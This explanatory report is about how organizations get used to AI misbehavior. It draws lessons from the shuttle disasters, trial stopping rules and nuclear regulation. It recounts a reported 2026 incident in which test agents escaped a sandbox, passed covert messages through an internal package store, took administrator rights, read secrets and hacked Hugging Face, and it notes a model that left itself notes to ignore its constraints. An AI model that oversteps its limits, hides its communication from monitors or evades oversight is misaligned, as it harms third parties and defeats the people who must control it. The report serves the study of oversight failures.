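# Institutional defenses against habituation to AI anomalies

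## What is habituation to AI anomalies, and how could an institution resist it?

Habituation to AI anomalies is the weakening of an organization's response to misbehavior by its AI models as that misbehavior becomes familiar. Companies that build advanced models often see them do things nobody asked for, such as cheating on a test or reporting a result they never obtained. Most of these episodes do no harm. An engineer who has seen fifty of them will react less strongly to the next one than to the first, and often that is sensible. Habituation becomes a problem when the episodes get worse but the reaction keeps weakening. Spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation had versions of this problem long before AI, and much of what people know about resisting it comes from those fields.

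AI developers encounter enough anomalies to get used to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the best-known case, in July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Scoop*, another Axios report (Mills, 2026). That is too many to treat as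 emergencies, so someone has to sort them, and the sorting rule determines which ones senior staff hear about.

An *anomaly* is an AI behavior that its developer did not intend and did not expect before it first appeared, whether or not it did harm. A behavior that recurs is still an anomaly, even if the developer has come to expect it. For example, a model might skip a step in a spreadsheet task without saying so. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a remaining safeguard. For example, a model might find a password to a hospital's network, try it, and fail only because the password expired that morning.

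The *alarm threshold* is the level of severity at which an anomaly triggers escalation, investigation or a halt. It may be set in a written policy or exist only in the habits of the people on shift. *Habituation* is a weakening response to repeated anomalies of the same or rising severity, with no new evidence that they are safe. *Threshold drift* is a change in an alarm threshold, written or unwritten, without a reasoned decision to change it. The two usually occur together, but habituation can also leave a written threshold unchanged if staff rate the next anomaly as less severe, so that it falls below the threshold.

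### The normalization of deviance

The standard account of such a slide concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold could disable the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she found in the archives that NASA had followed a clear decision procedure (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal. The shuttle's design allowed for no erosion of the seals. When erosion first appeared, engineers analyzed it, concluded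 that the joint could tolerate that much and more, and cleared the shuttle to fly. Their conclusion became the standard for judging the next eroded seal, and every safe return seemed to confirm it. During this time, NASA also waived the O-ring requirements (Retro Report, *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*). Vaughan wrote that engineers and managers had together arrived at a view of the problem that "allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Risk in the rules*).

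Competent people missed the trend partly because of the order in which the evidence reached them. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares Challenger with the shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after foam insulation from the fuel tank struck its wing, and finds the same patterns in both cases. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the fault. Some of the worst incidents came from circumstances so unusual that a repeat looked unlikely. Once damage became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

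The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likens NASA's store of past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each worse case engineers added. NASA labeled anomalies within that experience "in-family". It had introduced the label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant that foam strikes got less once they were classed as in-family. In October 2002, two missions before Columbia's final flight, a large piece of foam came off. Managers had logged earlier losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one the lower status of an "action" item.

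NASA became habituated only to problems that the shuttle had so far survived. During the same years it halted launches, sometimes for months, over faults such as wiring malfunctions that were obviously linked to losing a shuttle. This selective habituation is hard to spot from outside because an organization can truthfully point to all the times it stopped.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in December 2025, in an essay on the blog Embrace The Red, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger described a growing habit of letting language model output trigger consequential actions without checks, and attributed this drift to "temporary" shortcuts that become the new baseline and to companies that mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. In a blog post of the same title that brought the essay to more readers, Willison (2025) asked whether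 anyone would care about such weaknesses before one of them caused headline-grabbing economic harm.

Rehberger wrote mainly about products and the people who rely on them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) identified four conditions among AI developers that had also preceded earlier disasters: pressure to ship, confidence drawn from past success, an organizational structure that keeps safety findings from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They argue by analogy and acknowledge the limits of doing so. They chose their three historical examples (Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the examples can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

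### A threshold that drifts by itself

An organization can follow a reasonable-looking rule and never react, even as a problem gets worse. Suppose a developer scores the severity of each episode of some misbehavior. The first episode scores 10, and each later one scores 10% higher than the one before: 11, then 12.1, then 13.3. The developer reacts only when an episode's score exceeds the average of the previous three by 30%.

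Take the episode that scores 13.3. The three before it average 11.0, so it stands about 21% above them and nobody reacts. The next one is worse, but the average has risen too. For an episode of severity *s*, the comparison is always

*s* ÷ [(*s*/1.1 + *s*/1.1² + *s*/1.1³) / 3] ≈ 1.21

and so every later episode also comes out about 21% above the recent average. After the twenty-fifth rise the score is 108, nearly eleven times the starting point, and the rule still gives no reason to act. With a fixed limit of 20, the seventh rise brings the score to 19.5 and the eighth takes it to 21.4, over the limit.

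Tuning the moving rule has limited benefit. If the developer averaged the last five episodes instead of three, each new episode would be 32% above the average, which would trigger the alarm. But growth of 5% per episode would still not trigger it. Any rule of this form misses some rate of steady growth, because the baseline rises with the measurements.

A fixed limit can still fail if the people scoring episodes grow lenient. Suppose real severity starts at 10 and rises by 10% with each episode, but reviewers give each episode nine-tenths of the score it would have received under the standard used one episode earlier. Recorded severity then changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, each time. At the eighth rise, real severity is 21.4 but recorded severity is 9.2, even though the limit has not changed. NASA made this second kind of error when it logged the October 2002 foam loss as an "action"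 item.

Weather offers a real example of how a shifting baseline can make alarm fade while the problem remains. According to *Decoding climate anomalies*, a paper on how analysts should choose reference periods, most decision-makers would probably not class the heatwave of August 2003 as extreme if they compared it with the average for 2018–2022, a run of hot and dry years. They would if they compared it with a 30-year average. People seem to judge weather against the shorter baseline. Moore and colleagues, whose work *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* summarizes, found that the public's idea of normal weather adjusts over about five years, so extreme temperatures become less remarkable, but negative sentiment did not fall to match.

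### Telling learning from drift

An organization should worry less about a behavior when evidence shows that it is harmless. A defense against drift therefore has to distinguish this kind of learning from drift, or it will only make people keep reacting to things they have good reason to ignore.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test for written safety policies, based on when a developer revises them. Revisions that follow new safety information suggest learning, while those that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, suggest drift. The test is sensible but slow, since it needs a long series of revisions. A rival's release can also provide new safety information, in which case both explanations predict the same revision. Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence so far, including the policy revisions and the departures of safety researchers from leading companies,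 fits either explanation.

It is not settled whether AI developers are habituated at all. After the July 2026 incident, one blogger admitted in Unpredictable Tokens that a textbook case of misalignment did not feel like a big deal, since people already knew that models cheat on tests and can hack. The blogger also remarked on how easily expectations settle at a "new normal". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described nearly the opposite in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In their view, the misbehavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and society reacted fiercely to fairly small harms.

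The outcry is evidence that the world still notices AI anomalies, but it is weaker evidence about developers, because a company can treat anomalies as routine while people outside it object. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents.

### Five defenses

Industries with longer histories of accidents have developed several ways to interrupt habituation. Each acts on a different step in the process and does little unless a certain condition is met.

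| Defense | Step of the drift it interrupts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | People judge a new anomaly against the last one they accepted | A fixed reference |
| Tracking of near misses and their severity | People judge each episode alone, so nobody sees the trend | A memory |
| Treating small failures as warnings | Staff file a familiar anomaly as routine | Attention |
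| Independent investigators | Those with a stake in carrying on also supply the explanation | Independence |
| Rotation of outside reviewers | Reviewers come to share the organization's sense of what is normal | Fresh eyes |

Some of these defenses already have advocates in AI. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Barkett and colleagues want a form of the first defense, in which a developer may widen a model's release only with positive evidence that the next stage is safe. At NASA before Challenger, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to stop.

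The right-hand column matters as much as the left, because NASA had versions of several of these defenses and still lost two shuttles. Its pre-launch review was formal, adversarial and open to all, but Vaughan found that the reviewers relied on the project teams for information and so ratified the teams' conclusions. The internal safety organization depended on the agency it was checking for money and authority, and could not run its own tests. An external safety panel was independent, but it inspected too rarely and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. After Challenger, the agency also built data systems to record every anomaly and track trends, but it kept flying with a foam problem that dated from the first shuttle mission in 1981.

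## Which warnings came before the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident?

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, on-call responders traced a security alert to the same behavior, and on July 5, an outage led OpenAI to open a formal security incident. Testing continued after the first two signals and restarted within two days of the third. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from OpenAI's own technical report, published on August 26.

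The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and omitted some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. From the sandbox, agents could reach Artifactory, an internal store of approved software packages. They found ways to leave messages for one another in Artifactory and to reach the internet through it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

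### The timeline

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left the first note in Artifactory, asking for a missing file | No response on record |
| Around May 26 | Some got past a block on internet access | An internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| June 26–27 | They gained administrator rights over Artifactory and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders investigated and let the test continue |
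| July 4–5 | Their heavy use knocked Artifactory offline | Responders opened a security incident, found the compromise and began a rebuild |
| July 7–8 | They reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI realized |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
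| July 19 | They gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring alert led responders to start shutting down the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Some press accounts give dates that differ from those in OpenAI's report. Fortune (2026), describing a talk by OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference, traced the episode to May 7 and dated the entry into Hugging Face's servers to July 9. According to OpenAI's report, an agent first tried to reach outside files through Artifactory on May 8, and agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production machines on July 11. On July 9, they were intruding on an application hosted by a customer of another company, Modal. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face apparently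 did not communicate until July 20. However, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether its own data was affected.

### What staff did with each signal

Little is publicly known about the late-May signal. OpenAI has not named the team that saw the message board or disclosed whether the team told anyone. The first note was a request for a file that an agent needed for its task but could not reach, which may have looked more like a broken task than a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, said that people did not yet understand the wider implications.

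On June 27, responders investigated the alert and correctly concluded that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. This was two weeks before the intrusion, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has not published their reasons. Hacking may have looked normal to them in a hacking test. They may also have missed the most serious problem, which was that agents had taken administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26. The report first mentions responders finding that compromise on July 5.

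The July 5 response was much stronger. Responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered. They fixed the security flaw but did not address the behavior that had led agents to find it. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight on July 8 (UTC), the day after testing resumed, and had a new board by that afternoon.

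OpenAI then took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own agents. The alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine underlying the sandbox. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

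### Was it habituation?

OpenAI's response grew as the three signals became more serious, from nothing on record in May to an investigation in June and a shutdown and rebuild in July. Habituation would have shown up as a weakening response. But none of these responses dealt with the agents' conduct.

Better evidence for habituation comes from an OpenAI employee quoted anonymously in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The employee said the breach looked to outsiders like a big warning shot, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." Models had broken out of sandboxes before, the employee added, and staff always tried to patch the holes but could not patch everything. This routine resembles the cycle of repair and reassurance that Vaughan found at NASA.

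In September, OpenAI explained that it had not disclosed another episode, in which its agents took over a German wiki, because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. NASA reasoned in much the same way when it classed foam strikes as in-family. But OpenAI's decision was about publicity and came after the Hugging Face breach, so it is weak evidence of what responders were thinking in June.

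There is also evidence against habituation at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the breach, describes how the company suspended internal access to a different model after that model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring. This response shows that OpenAI had not become habituated to every anomaly, but it may still have become habituated to some, as NASA did.

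Four other explanations could account for the missed warnings.

Poor routing between teams fits the events of July 5 well. By then one team and a group of on-call responders had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about it. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. But routing cannot fully explain June 27, when the people advising on whether to stop the test already had the key facts.

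OpenAI may have had too few staff to monitor its tests. According to Engadget, Reuters' sources said OpenAI ran many tests at once, which made them hard for employees to monitor. That could help explain why nobody noticed the intrusion as it happened. On June 27, though, staff had enough time to trace the alert to its cause.

The employee who spoke to TIME said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI confirmed that its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after studying this behavior, so the exact margin deserves some caution. The missing monitors probably explain much of the silence between July 8 and July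 19, but not the earlier failures, because people saw those signals.

OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, so the June responders may not have imagined that a message board could lead to such an attack. Ignorance is the hardest explanation to separate from habituation, because someone who dismisses an anomaly because it is new and looks harmless leaves the same record as someone who has seen many like it.

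The best-supported explanations are poor routing of warnings and missing monitors, because OpenAI admitted to both. Habituation is plausible but unproven. It could also have contributed to the routing failure, since people rarely pass on news they consider routine. The case for habituation depends mainly on the June 27 decision, which OpenAI has not explained.

When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Staff who watched only the overall rate could have become used to the behavior without noticing that it was getting worse.

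### What the public record leaves out

To test for habituation properly, an investigator would need to know how staff rated earlier sandbox escapes, what written threshold (if any) applied on June 27, and whom the late-May team told. None of this is public. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and is reviewing its response process separately. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, covered only July 7 to 13. All three signals came before that period.

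Legal inquiries may reveal more about earlier warnings. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its records on any internal review and any earlier unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general also issued a subpoena.

OpenAI judged its lapses slightly differently in the two documents it published on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in the accompanying post that they "should have".

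### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and on July 25 stopped all training and use of the research model. It temporarily paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. By late August some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. A month later OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. A spokesperson told Mills that this was not its first pause and probably would not be its last.

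OpenAI's longer-term changes match the causes it admitted to. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also writing rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

The most important change for habituation is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they should have paused the test if the alert counted as severe enough. But OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it announced the rule, and staff who had come to see message boards as minor could rate the next one too low to trigger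 a pause.

### The widening log review

OpenAI also searched its records for other episodes. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment*, that by August 1 it had found more agents that had escaped containment. According to CTech's account of the story, one source described those cases as limited and believed none of the agents had left OpenAI's own network.

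Later discoveries were harder to play down. The German wiki episode began in mid-May, around the time the first message board appeared in Artifactory, and involved more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Reuters also reported that the review had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September.

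On September 17, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehavior and published its first six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in training that left itself notes 27 times to disregard its normal constraints. In another case, agents again used Artifactory as a message board. The tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported later that month are not directly comparable with Reuters' two dozen, because they cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI and include failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

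TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity by September 26. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Even so, OpenAI did not discover until September 29 that agents had entered an Australian state government website in June. The responders who let the test continue that month were therefore judging one message board without knowing how much else agents were doing.

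## Can criteria fixed in advance keep alarm thresholds from drifting?

If OpenAI had no written threshold for the alert of June 27, 2026, its on-call staff had to decide what counted as serious while they were judging the alert itself. A *precommitment* is a rule, adopted before the evidence arrives, that ties a stated finding to a stated action. The people who write the rule do not yet know which result will be inconvenient, and anyone who later wants a more lenient standard has to change the rule or break it.

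Criteria fixed in advance have a mixed record. Clinical trials and nuclear plants rely on them every day, but NASA set one for the shuttle's booster joints in July 1985 and then waived it for every flight until Challenger was lost.

### The five parts of a precommitment

A complete precommitment has a measurable trigger, a required test for it, a required action, a named decider and a rule for amendment. The cancer trial CAIRO6 comes close to having all five. Its protocol, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, requires an analysis once 80 patients have finished treatment. The trial stops if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the control group. Independent experts advise a steering committee, which makes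 the final decision. The protocol has no full procedure for amending these limits, but the steering committee must tell the ethics committee whenever it departs from the experts' advice.

People may not report even a startling measurement if no criterion covers it. On the morning of the Challenger launch, an ice inspection crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster. The crew did not report the reading because NASA had no launch criterion for surface temperature, according to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

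A trigger is also useless if nobody has to run the test. In December 1983, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center told Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, to find out by the end of May 1984 how a routine leak check affected the putty protecting the O-rings. In March 1985, Marshall staff were still complaining that Thiokol had done nothing, and the shuttle had kept flying.

If the rule requires no particular action, staff can satisfy it by holding a meeting. If it doesn't assign the decision to anyone, whoever most wants to carry on tends to make it. And if there is no procedure for changing the rule, people stuck with a bad threshold can only obey it or ignore it. Once they have ignored it for a good reason, they will find it easier to ignore again.

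### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Researchers often check a trial's results before it ends so that they don't keep giving patients the worse treatment. But each check is another chance for luck to look like a real effect. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time between equal treatments. With two checks on separate patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Successive checks in a trial share patients, which lowers the chance to 8.3% if the checks are evenly spaced. Five such checks raise it to 14.2% and twenty to 24.8%, according to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, lecture slides from a University of Washington course. With endless checks, a false alarm is certain. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, published in 1978, also gives 14% for five checks.

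Repeating a safety test until the model passes lowers the real standard, even if the written pass mark stays the same. Suppose an AI model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing a given run by luck. If its developer reruns the test with fresh questions and accepts the first pass, the model has a 22.6% chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵).

Trial statisticians solve the problem by demanding stronger evidence at each check, with limits they set before the trial starts. In the widely used O'Brien–Fleming method, the limit at check number *i* is

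*z* = *a* / √*i*

where *z* measures how far the result lies from "no difference", in standard errors, and *a* is a constant chosen to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For five evenly spaced checks, *a* is 4.562.

| Check | Result needed to stop (*z*) | Equivalent two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

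Early in the trial, only a very large difference stops it. By the last check, the limit is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the researchers lose little by having checked earlier. In an example from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early check raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519.

The method also works if the schedule changes. Researchers may fix in advance how fast they will use up the 5% allowance as data accumulate, then calculate the limit for each check when they reach it. SISCER works through a trial planned to run until 200 patients have died. A first check at the 58th death uses up almost none of the allowance and requires a *z* of 4.00. If the second check comes at the 110th death, its limit is 2.81, and the limit at the end is 1.97. Researchers can move the checks without changing the total allowance, but they must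 not choose the dates based on the results so far.

A data monitoring committee usually applies these limits. Its three to nine outside experts see the interim results and advise the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, calls for each protocol to specify any stopping guidelines, who will see the interim results and who can end the trial.

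Departures from stopping rules are hard to count, or even define, because many protocols let a committee recommend continuing past a limit. SISCER teaches that sponsors "almost always" accept a committee's recommendation, but it gives no count, and the recommendation may itself be to continue past a limit. The SPIRIT guideline quotes a model passage in which researchers reserve the right to continue after crossing either of their limits. The WOMAN-2 trial tested a drug against heavy bleeding after childbirth. Its analysis plan, *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, generally calls for a difference of at least three standard errors, but adds that no purely mathematical rule can define proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Tranexamic Acid versus Placebo to Prevent Blood Transfusion during Radical Cystectomy*, a trial protocol, has no stopping rule and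 leaves the decision to the board's clinical judgment. Good doctors may well use that freedom wisely, but an outsider could not tell whether their standard had slipped.

Clinical trials are also an imperfect comparison for AI anomalies because O'Brien–Fleming limits mostly stop researchers from declaring success too early, whereas a habituated organization reacts to danger too late. Rules about harm can be looser. The sepsis trial described in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, for example, had a numerical limit for benefit but no predefined one for safety. Trials therefore show that a whole profession can get used to setting numerical limits in advance, but they are weaker evidence that doing so makes people respond to warnings.

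### The shuttle's launch constraint

NASA's rule concerned danger. In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster joint from a shuttle flight that had launched in April. The main O-ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the maximum of 0.090 inches that their model predicted. For the first time, gas had also eroded the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, the constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

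Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He testified to the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant having to "address" the problem at the review before each flight. When the chairman, William Rogers, asked whether that meant thinking about it, Mulloy replied that it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage fell within NASA's experience. He was judging whether the fault was worse than before, while Marshall's written definition depended on whether it would happen again.

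Mulloy did have a technical argument. The faulty ring had passed a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch, possibly because putty had hidden the leak. Marshall had since doubled the pressure, which would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. But the higher pressure also left holes in the putty, and Mulloy agreed that such holes were the main cause of erosion. The leak check that justified each waiver was therefore making O-ring damage more common. The share of flights with damage in this joint had risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase from 50 to 100 pounds, and it reached 88% at 200 pounds.

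Few people were in a position to object. The Presidential Commission found that the head of shuttle flights at NASA headquarters, the shuttle program manager and the launch director did not know about the constraint or its waivers, although NASA's procedures required Marshall to report constraints to higher management. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint either, but letters from the company cited the number of the record that contained it.

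Even on paper, the constraint was gone before Challenger launched. In December 1985, according to the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed. Thiokol requested closure while it was still looking for a fix. Asked why, Russell told the Presidential Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request. Staff nevertheless marked the problem closed in the tracking system on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, so nobody raised it as an open constraint when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

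The constraint was also too narrow. It covered the joint at the booster's nozzle, but the joint that destroyed Challenger was a *field joint*, which connected two segments of the booster. The physicist and astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked why Mulloy had not constrained both, since the damage had shown that the erosion analysis was unreliable. Mulloy answered that erosion of a backup ring was new and had occurred only in the nozzle joint. Strict enforcement would still have grounded the shuttle for a time, but engineers could then have fixed the nozzle joint and resumed flights with the field joint unchanged.

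On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold and recommended a minimum of 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. They had set this limit only that day, and Marshall's managers challenged it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove it, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation.

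### Limiting conditions at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants follow stricter rules set in advance. Federal regulations (eCFR) define a *limiting condition for operation* as the lowest level of equipment performance required to run a plant safely. If equipment falls below that level, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy already written into the plant's technical specifications, such as repairing the equipment within a set time.

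If the operator can do neither, it must shut the reactor down on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone at the plant is alarmed. Under standard wording from 1980 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, operators had one hour to bring the reactor to hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

The regulator can relax a limiting condition for a short time by agreeing not to enforce it. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out the procedure. The head of one of the agency's regional offices, or a delegate, makes the decision and must first get agreement from headquarters. The operator has to explain why it could not have avoided the situation and show that the extra risk is minimal. One way to do so is to calculate

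added probability of core damage = (damage rate with the fault − normal damage rate) × time

and keep the result at or below 5 in 10 million. If a fault added a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, for example, the operator could stay within the limit for about 44 hours. Agency staff make their own risk assessment as well, if time allows. While they deliberate, the original rule stays in force, and if they run out of time the operator must comply with it.

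An operator may not use the procedure for planned maintenance, to exceed a safety limit in its license, or to revive a request for a license change that the agency has already turned down on technical grounds.

The agency also publishes every relaxation. NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 for 2003, five for 2024 and two for 2025 up to December 9. This decline does not prove that discipline improved, because operators may have had less need to ask. The list also shows two refusals since 2000, but that low number does not prove that the regulator is too lenient, because operators first discuss problems informally with its staff and may drop weak requests. Outsiders can still use the list to see which plants receive repeated relaxations. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, for instance, had eight relaxations and one refusal between 2007 and 2024.

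### Who could relax the rule

| | Shuttle launch constraint | Reactor limiting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who could relax it | The project manager who had imposed it | A regional head of the regulator, with headquarters' agreement |
| Who could find out | Those involved at Marshall, but in practice not the officials in charge of the launch | Anyone |
| Who had to prove what | On the last night, engineers had to prove the launch unsafe | The operator has to prove that the added risk is minimal |
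| What happened if nobody decided | The shuttle flew | The reactor shuts down |

The last two rows look most important, though two cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most, and the reactor rules also have the force of law. A rule that lapses when nobody mentions it depends on someone raising it before every flight, and a single clerical error was enough to make this one lapse. When inaction leads to shutdown, whoever wants to continue has to make the case for it.

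Publicity is probably weaker, since a listed entry can't stop anything unless somebody reads it, and publicity is also easy to withdraw. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, told the NRC's inspectors they need not document their leniency toward certain late non-emergency reports. That memo did not concern limiting conditions, but it shows that the agency can relax other rules without leaving a case-by-case record. An outside regulator can drift too, as the NRC did over the corroding Davis-Besse reactor.

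Clinical trials manage with less separation, because the sponsor makes the final decision. Independent advisers restrain the sponsor, and in trials such as CAIRO6 it must also report any departure from their advice.

### When the threshold is wrong

People who fix a threshold in advance know less than they will later, so they may set it in the wrong place. NASA's written temperature limit for launching the shuttle was 31°F, which was too low to prevent the Challenger launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Presidential Commission that the launch would not have gone ahead if the limit had been 53°F. He was speaking with hindsight, but the claim is plausible. Launch staff treated the written criteria as binding, so a higher limit might have stopped the launch even though the engineers failed to do so by arguing against it.

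A threshold can also be too strict. Shutting down a reactor disturbs it, and if some of its safety equipment is already broken, the disturbance may be more dangerous than running the reactor for another day while the equipment is repaired. NRC's *Issue 59* compares the two risks and finds that which is greater depends on how likely a shutdown is to interrupt the flow of water to the reactor. An organization that always followed its original rule would sometimes choose the more dangerous option.

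AI developers are especially likely to set their thresholds wrong because the thresholds concern systems nobody has built before. A commitment they could never revise would be foolish, and they would probably end up ignoring it. But they can require revisions to be slow, public and explained, so that changing a threshold looks different from failing to apply it.

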